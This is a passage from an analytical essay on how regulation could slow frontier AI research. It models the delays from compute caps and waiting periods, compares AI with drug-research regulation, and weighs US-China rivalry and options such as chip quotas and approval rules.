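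Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI systems in the model would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. A regulation that cut compute growth by the same amount would cause the same delays in the model.

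The model assumes that research labour, human or artificial, does not limit progress, which was a reasonable simplification in 2025 but is harder to defend now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If compute were the only cause, its growth rate would also have had to almost double. The two doubling times are not strictly comparable because METR has moved to harder tasks, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI research labour explains some of the acceleration. If so, the model overestimates how much a compute slowdown would delay progress.

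Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting the compute used to improve AI capabilities would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Under their rule, from January 2027 companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities, and could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Companies would report how they use their compute, and auditors would check the reports.

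A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company today, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier training runs, its research compute would return to its earlier level in about 11 months. At threefold growth, this would take 16 months. The 64% is an illustration, not a reported figure, and the calculation ignores any gains in how efficiently companies use their remaining compute. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

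### How six weeks become two or three days

Suppose the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If all progress stopped during a wait of 60 to 90 days, the field would lose 0.55 to 0.82 of a doubling. A model that would otherwise have handled ten-hour tasks would handle tasks of about 5.7 to 6.8 hours.

A complete stop for 42 days, the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, would set progress back by 0.38 of a doubling. Lifland's median estimate is a slowdown of two to three days, which is only about 0.02 of a doubling, or 5% to 7% of the 42 days.

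The delay slows research so little because Anthropic has postponed one run, and its researchers can still test new methods, prepare data and use their existing models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12% less compute for the same result. By January the company should have almost all the methods it would have had without the delay. It loses six weeks of whatever the new model would have contributed to research.

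Customers may still get the new model six weeks late. The estimated delay of two to three days applies to dangerous capabilities, which would arrive some time afterwards. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly understates this delay, and the result would be quite different if the company also stopped its experiments.

### Rivals, repeated waits and AI researchers

A company that waits alone may not delay the field at all. If it is in second place, the frontier is not delayed. If it leads by 30 days and stops all work for 42 days, its closest rival passes it and the frontier is delayed by 30 days. If every company stops for 42 days, the field loses 42 days. But if every company postponed a pretraining run, as Anthropic did, the field would lose only two or three days, because research would continue.

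For this to hold worldwide, "every company" would have to include Chinese ones. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have worse methods to steal and weaker models to distil. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts less weight on the lead in months, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute turns more directly into research speed as AI does more of the research. Parrack acknowledges the objection that this argument depends on export controls holding.

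Amodei's proposed waiting periods restrict the use of a new model in research, not its training, so the loss depends on how much better the new model is than the one it replaces. If research with the new model runs x times as fast, the pass-through is 1 − 1/x:

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Pass-through | Days lost in one 60-day wait | Days lost with three waits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
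| 10% faster | 9% | 5.5 | 16 |
| 25% faster | 20% | 12 | 36 |
| 50% faster | 33% | 20 | 60 |
| Twice as fast | 50% | 30 | 90 |
| Research impossible without it | 100% | 60 | 180 |

The twofold acceleration METR found reflects everything that changed at Anthropic over about a year, so a single new model probably adds much less. The upper rows probably better describe late 2026. If AI takes over more of the research and each generation improves on the last by a wider margin, the same rule will slow progress more.

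The published forecasts follow this pattern. Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
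| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The delays grow with each later milestone and end up longer than any single wait. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions. The agreement between the two sources is only weak evidence that they are right, because both used the same group's modelling. If that modelling is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, all the estimates are wrong.

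In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a compute cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period that forces companies to use older models has its main effect in the long term. They would combine the two if politics allowed.

A fixed wait also postpones more progress when progress is faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration keeps compounding. If the doubling time fell from 110 days to 55, a complete 60-day stop would postpone 1.1 doublings instead of 0.55, though the delay would still be 60 days.

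### Catching up after a pause

Almost all progress during a short delay comes from work that never stopped, whereas catch-up means faster progress after the delay ends. People who expect catch-up in AI often speak of an overhang, in which chips and ideas accumulate during the pause and companies then use them all at once.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple possibilities for what happens after a pause. Companies might jump to the level they would have reached without the pause, or they might resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. The actual outcome would probably be somewhere in between, and AI Impacts doubts that history offers a good analogue.

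The equations of Whitfill and colleagues support the view that AI progress would jump back towards its old path after a pause, although they were studying slowdowns, not pauses. If a rule capped training runs for a year while companies kept buying chips and experimenting, training compute and the time horizon would return to their old paths when the rule ended. If the rule also capped experiments, the algorithms would be behind, but the gap would halve within months because each year's experiments are much larger than the last year's. The delay would last only if the rule also stopped companies from acquiring the chips.

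AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. Figures from Gundlach and colleagues give a rough answer. The Transformer already existed, so a developer in 2018 would have lacked only the better balance between model size and training data and some of the smaller improvements. Together these were equivalent to about ten times more compute at 2023 compute levels. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is about 17 months of growth, much less than the five years between 2018 and 2023. This supports fairly strong catch-up, but the estimate leaves out the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together, which companies learned by building successively larger models.

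That practical experience is one of AI Impacts' main reasons for doubting that progress would fully catch up after a pause. A very large training run goes better if the company has recently done one a tenth the size. Successful models also bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, and they speed up research directly. A pause interrupts all of these. The direct effect on research matters much more now that AI does a substantial part of the work at leading companies, so a pause in the use of new models should leave a more lasting gap than it would have in 2023.

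A rule's design can affect how much companies catch up. A sudden repeal, such as after a court ruling or a scare about foreign progress, would let companies use their accumulated chips all at once, whereas a gradually rising ceiling would not. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) favors delaying companies' internal use of new models over delaying training, partly because unused algorithmic improvements build up when training is delayed.

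### What safety rules cost

Many proposed AI rules require companies to do extra work but impose no wait or cap. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and report dangerous results.

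Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already do such tests, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested ten times that figure, or 1% of training costs. Further rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

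These are informal guesses by a supporter of AI safety rules, and the training cost is the least certain of them. But the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If compute grows fivefold a year, losing 0.1% of it sets a company back by about five hours, losing 1% by about two days, and losing 10% by about three weeks.

Alexander distinguishes these rules from laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their systems for discrimination. He expects such laws to burden small organisations far more than frontier developers, and so to slow AI adoption more than AI research.

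Safety work can also use compute without slowing research, depending on where the compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive on the same dates as before if the extra chips for safety come from those serving customers, but later if they come from capability research. In the model's baseline, taking compute from customers early on reduces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the exact figures mean little. A regulator who measured only how much compute a company uses for safety could not tell whether a safety requirement had slowed research or only slowed service to customers.

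## Whether the drug record applies to AI

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of how far delays would slow AI, whereas drug research has a record of more than half a century. The argument from that record to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulatory friction reduced research on controlled drugs.
2. It did so by making supplies scarce, delaying projects and deterring researchers from applying.
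3. Governments can expose AI research to the same causes.
4. Therefore, friction would slow frontier AI research.

The argument that regulation would slow AI research as it slowed research on scheduled drugs is strongest on supply, because governments can control advanced chips about as well as they control drugs. It is weakest on deterrence, because the leading AI companies can pay for almost any amount of paperwork. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that no difference between the two fields cancels the effect.

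### A field that few people would pay for

Regulatory friction stopped some drug research, such as Harold Abramson's work with LSD patients and late-stage trials of American-grown cannabis. But laboratory work on psychedelics continued, and papers on cannabis multiplied. The first premise therefore holds for some kinds of research, mainly trials in people, but is doubtful for drug research as a whole.

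Scarce supply is the best documented of the three causes. About 70 investigators lost their permission when Sandoz withdrew LSD. Delay is harder to assess because the DEA's review is only one of many steps. Deterrence is also hard to assess because nobody has counted the scientists who never applied.

Psychedelic research was also unusually easy to stop, because few people with money wanted it to continue after Sandoz lost interest. Once donors paid for trials, the field grew quickly even though the drugs stayed in Schedule I. The same obstacles might therefore slow a field with rich sponsors much less.

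### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Large training clusters are hard to hide because they contain tens of thousands of chips and use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them.

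This last property is the closest parallel to the drug record. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. LSD had one lawful American supplier in 1965, but illegal chemists could make it too. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip in a secret laboratory, so people who want to escape the controls have to smuggle chips, rent them or use worse ones.

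However, unlike a drug, which is used up in an experiment, a chip works for years, so cutting off new chips would slow the growth of compute without reducing what companies already have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of all their capital spending to date. Much of that went on buildings and equipment other than AI chips, but the total suggests that these companies could keep doing a great deal of research after a cut-off.

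Control over compute also weakens as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. Some specialised models have never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth as much as GPT-4. But Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep needing more compute than their predecessors. If so, chip controls will remain a way to slow frontier research even after they can no longer stop anyone from obtaining today's capabilities.

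### Billions in revenue, and larger bills

AI differs from LSD most sharply in the money behind it. Sandoz, whose patent had expired, gave LSD up when it became an embarrassment. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, which did much to revive psychedelic research, has raised about $130 million in 40 years.

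Under the project rule given at the start, the cost of compliance, F, is almost irrelevant when the value, V, is high. A $100 million compliance bill would be 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. The company could also hire staff to file applications early and work on other projects while it waited. Deterrence, meaning that researchers give up because of the forms, is therefore implausible at the frontier.

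Money helps less when supplies are scarce or permission is refused. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports. Anthropic could not have paid to restore customers' access to Fable 5 on the evening the Commerce Department restricted it.

Big companies can fight restrictions, though. The department withdrew the June order a week after a customer sued, although it may have had other reasons. Lyle Craker, by contrast, spent 12 years seeking permission to grow cannabis for research and lost. Sastry and colleagues expect chipmakers to oppose any production limit that reduces their profits.

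High revenue can also make a company more vulnerable to delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would still owe these payments if a rule kept its new models off the market for a year. A university that cannot start a drug trial loses time and some salaries, but it rarely owes billions for a laboratory it isn't using.

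### Other differences between the fields

| Feature | Controlled drugs | Frontier AI | Field that friction should slow more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Often one | One or two at key stages of chipmaking | Similar |
| Money at stake | Small grants and donations for psychedelics | Billions of dollars a quarter | Drugs |
| Research bodies | Universities, hospitals and non-profits | Large companies with many lawyers | Drugs |
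| Treaties | Almost worldwide | None comparable | Drugs |
| Stigma and careers | Senior scientists warned juniors off psychedelics | Very high pay and demand | Drugs |
| Length of a step | Often years | Weeks or months | AI, if each step needs permission |
| Work without the controlled input | Surveys and hospital records | Theory, but few experiments | AI |

Most rows of the table suggest that AI is harder to slow, but the length of a research step can outweigh several of the others. If a company waited the DEA's median 56 days before every 95-day training run and did nothing in the meantime, it would make 37% less progress. The same wait before each three-year drug study would reduce progress by 5%. AI companies would find other work to do while they waited, so 37% is an upper limit.

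The last row is less favourable to regulators than it looks. Almost every AI experiment needs chips, but many need only a few, whereas a psychiatrist cannot run any part of a psilocybin trial without psilocybin. Peter Barnett's catalogue of training methods suggests that researchers could have discovered about half of the methods with eight chips.

Career incentives push researchers away from scheduled drugs but towards frontier AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion. Fear of the technology has not created much stigma so far. Machine-learning researchers in a survey typically put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%, yet the field kept growing. Stigma could still increase. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July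 2026 asking for the means to pace automated AI research. They wanted a rule that would bind everyone, which is different from refusing to do the work.

### Katja Grace's case for restraint

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people overestimate the economic forces behind new technology. The essay lists technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethical concerns despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and new recreational drugs. Small obstacles can delay progress too. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

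The list is good evidence against the claim that nobody can slow a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence about restrictions short of a ban, because some of the examples are bans. The FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace also chose cases in which progress did slow, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail. And the essay appeared in December 2022, before most of the spending described above.

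Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected that regulation would fail to slow AI because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace replies that medical research is on her list of technologies that have been slowed. If regulators can delay vaccines, popular benefits alone do not protect a technology from being slowed.

### The argument from rivalry

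Opponents have a better reason to think AI is different, which is that restricting it might give a rival country an advantage. Restricting LSD research gives a rival little advantage. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that their advantage in compute makes this possible. If governments believe this, they may refuse to restrict AI research at all, or may lift the restrictions when a rival gets close.

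Grace answers with a simple game between two players who each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player ten units instead. The expected results for one player are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
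| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying its rival. If both hold back, neither gains by building alone, so neither is bound to race. This depends on the chance of disaster. With the same payoffs, a player should build whatever its rival does if that chance is below 45%, and hold back whatever its rival does if it is above 90%.

Grace invented the payoffs to show that racing is not automatically rational. Opponents can accept the game but reject the 50% figure. Amodei, for example, believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, in which case the game favours building. The players may also disagree about the danger. Grace concedes that holding back makes little sense against a rival who is racing by mistake, and recommends talking to them, which may be difficult. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September 2026 that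 China was calling the American proposals a "Cold War tactic".

Even a government that distrusts its rival may have room to slow down. Lifland and colleagues, who support slower development, estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. That is longer than the present gap because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The estimate also implies that friction in one country can slow the world's frontier for only a limited time. Lifland would go further and pause AI research soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

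Light rules would hardly affect the AI race between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten calculates that safety rules that add 2% to training costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. It also cites a projection that selling China more advanced chips would cut the advantage to about twofold. The calculation covers only rules that cost money, so it would not apply to a rule that made American companies wait several months before each training run.

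Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, points out that the objection does not apply to every rule. Strict limits on large training runs would slow American companies, but requiring incident reports or clarifying who is liable for harm would not. Restrictions on publishing research would slow foreign rivals more than American companies. The effect of the stricter rules depends mostly on whether the United States could make foreign companies follow them and whether American companies could leave. A company's programmers could move easily, and although it could not move data centres that cost billions of dollars, it might rent or build others abroad.

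Amodei's answer to the objection is that the United States can restrain China by other means, such as chip controls, and has a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Rivalry with China is therefore a strong argument against a long American slowdown but a much weaker one against a short delay. Rivalry between American companies is easier to manage because one law can bind them all.

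### Which rules would slow whom

Different forms of friction have very different effects. The entries in the table are for rules adopted by one country, such as the United States. The exception is limiting chip production, which would need the cooperation of the few countries that dominate the supply chain.

| Rule | Effect on the whole field | Effect on the lead | Universities and small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
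| One approval before release | Small | Favours companies that get approval quickly | High cost unless exempt |
| Approval for every large training run | Large among the companies covered | Favours foreign rivals | Little cost until their runs reach the threshold |
| Limit on chip production | Large and almost worldwide | Favours the richest buyers and makers of uncontrolled chips | High cost, through prices |
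| Duty to notify the government | Very small | Almost none | Little cost if the threshold is high |

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models pose risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Like the voluntary scheme already in place, requiring one approval before release would mostly affect customers and revenue, unless the law also stopped the company from using the model internally.

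The order in which companies get approval could still change their positions relative to one another. The first company with a new AI capability might wait longest, as the first companies to develop new medical devices did. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as slow-moving. If a regulator took as long to write its criteria as the FDA did for drug-coated stents, several generations of models would come out before it finished.

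**Requiring approval for every large training run** is the design most likely to slow research, because companies would have to wait each time. They would try to reduce the wait by applying early, doing more experiments too small to need approval, or improving finished models instead of training new ones. American companies would lose ground to any foreign rival that did not have to wait.

The compute threshold determines which developers bear the burden of regulation. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, applied some of its reporting requirements to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would cost at least $100 million in rented compute, far more than a university or start-up could afford. But a company whose largest run was a twenty-fifth of the threshold would reach it in two years if the compute it used grew fivefold a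 year. A fixed threshold that spares small firms today could therefore cover many of them later, and raising it would exempt more capable models.

Approval also gives officials discretion. Lifland and colleagues warn that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. They think limits on how companies divide their compute would be harder to abuse, because every company would face the same percentages. One of their options would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research with published results. This would slow capability research across the American industry but leave the companies in roughly the same order.

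It could also reduce their resistance. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute away from capability research raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%. With enough demand, a company could earn more while its research slowed. Researchers received no such compensation under drug rules.

A limit on capability itself would be harder to define. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but note that companies could game it. For instance, a company could make a very capable model avoid the letter Z, which would presumably worsen its score on ordinary text.

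A quota on chip production would slow the growth of compute for everyone who relied on the same factories. Sastry and colleagues expect it to raise prices, which would most hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips. The four companies in Fitzgerald's figures plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, so they could outbid any university. The quota would also discourage investment in new factories, which take years to build, so supply would not recover quickly if the government lifted it.

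Alternatively, a government reserve would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them gradually, perhaps after a review every six months. It could set aside cheap chips for universities and refuse large orders from companies it had not vetted. But the chips would lose value in storage. Officials would also gain an unusual degree of power over a whole industry, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have it.

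An export limit has almost the opposite purpose from a quota. It keeps chips from particular buyers and leaves more for everyone else, so it mainly affects who is ahead. It could even speed up frontier research if the extra chips went to the leading companies.

**A duty to notify** would cause almost no direct delay if a company could start work as soon as it reported a training run. The reported information might still lead to stricter rules or leak to competitors. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, so state laws could add paperwork. Large companies could handle 50 sets of forms more easily than small ones, just as large universities cope better with separate state and federal drug licences.

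The information an application requires matters as much as its timing. Abramson faced no waiting period in 1963, but he could not complete his application without Sandoz's data.
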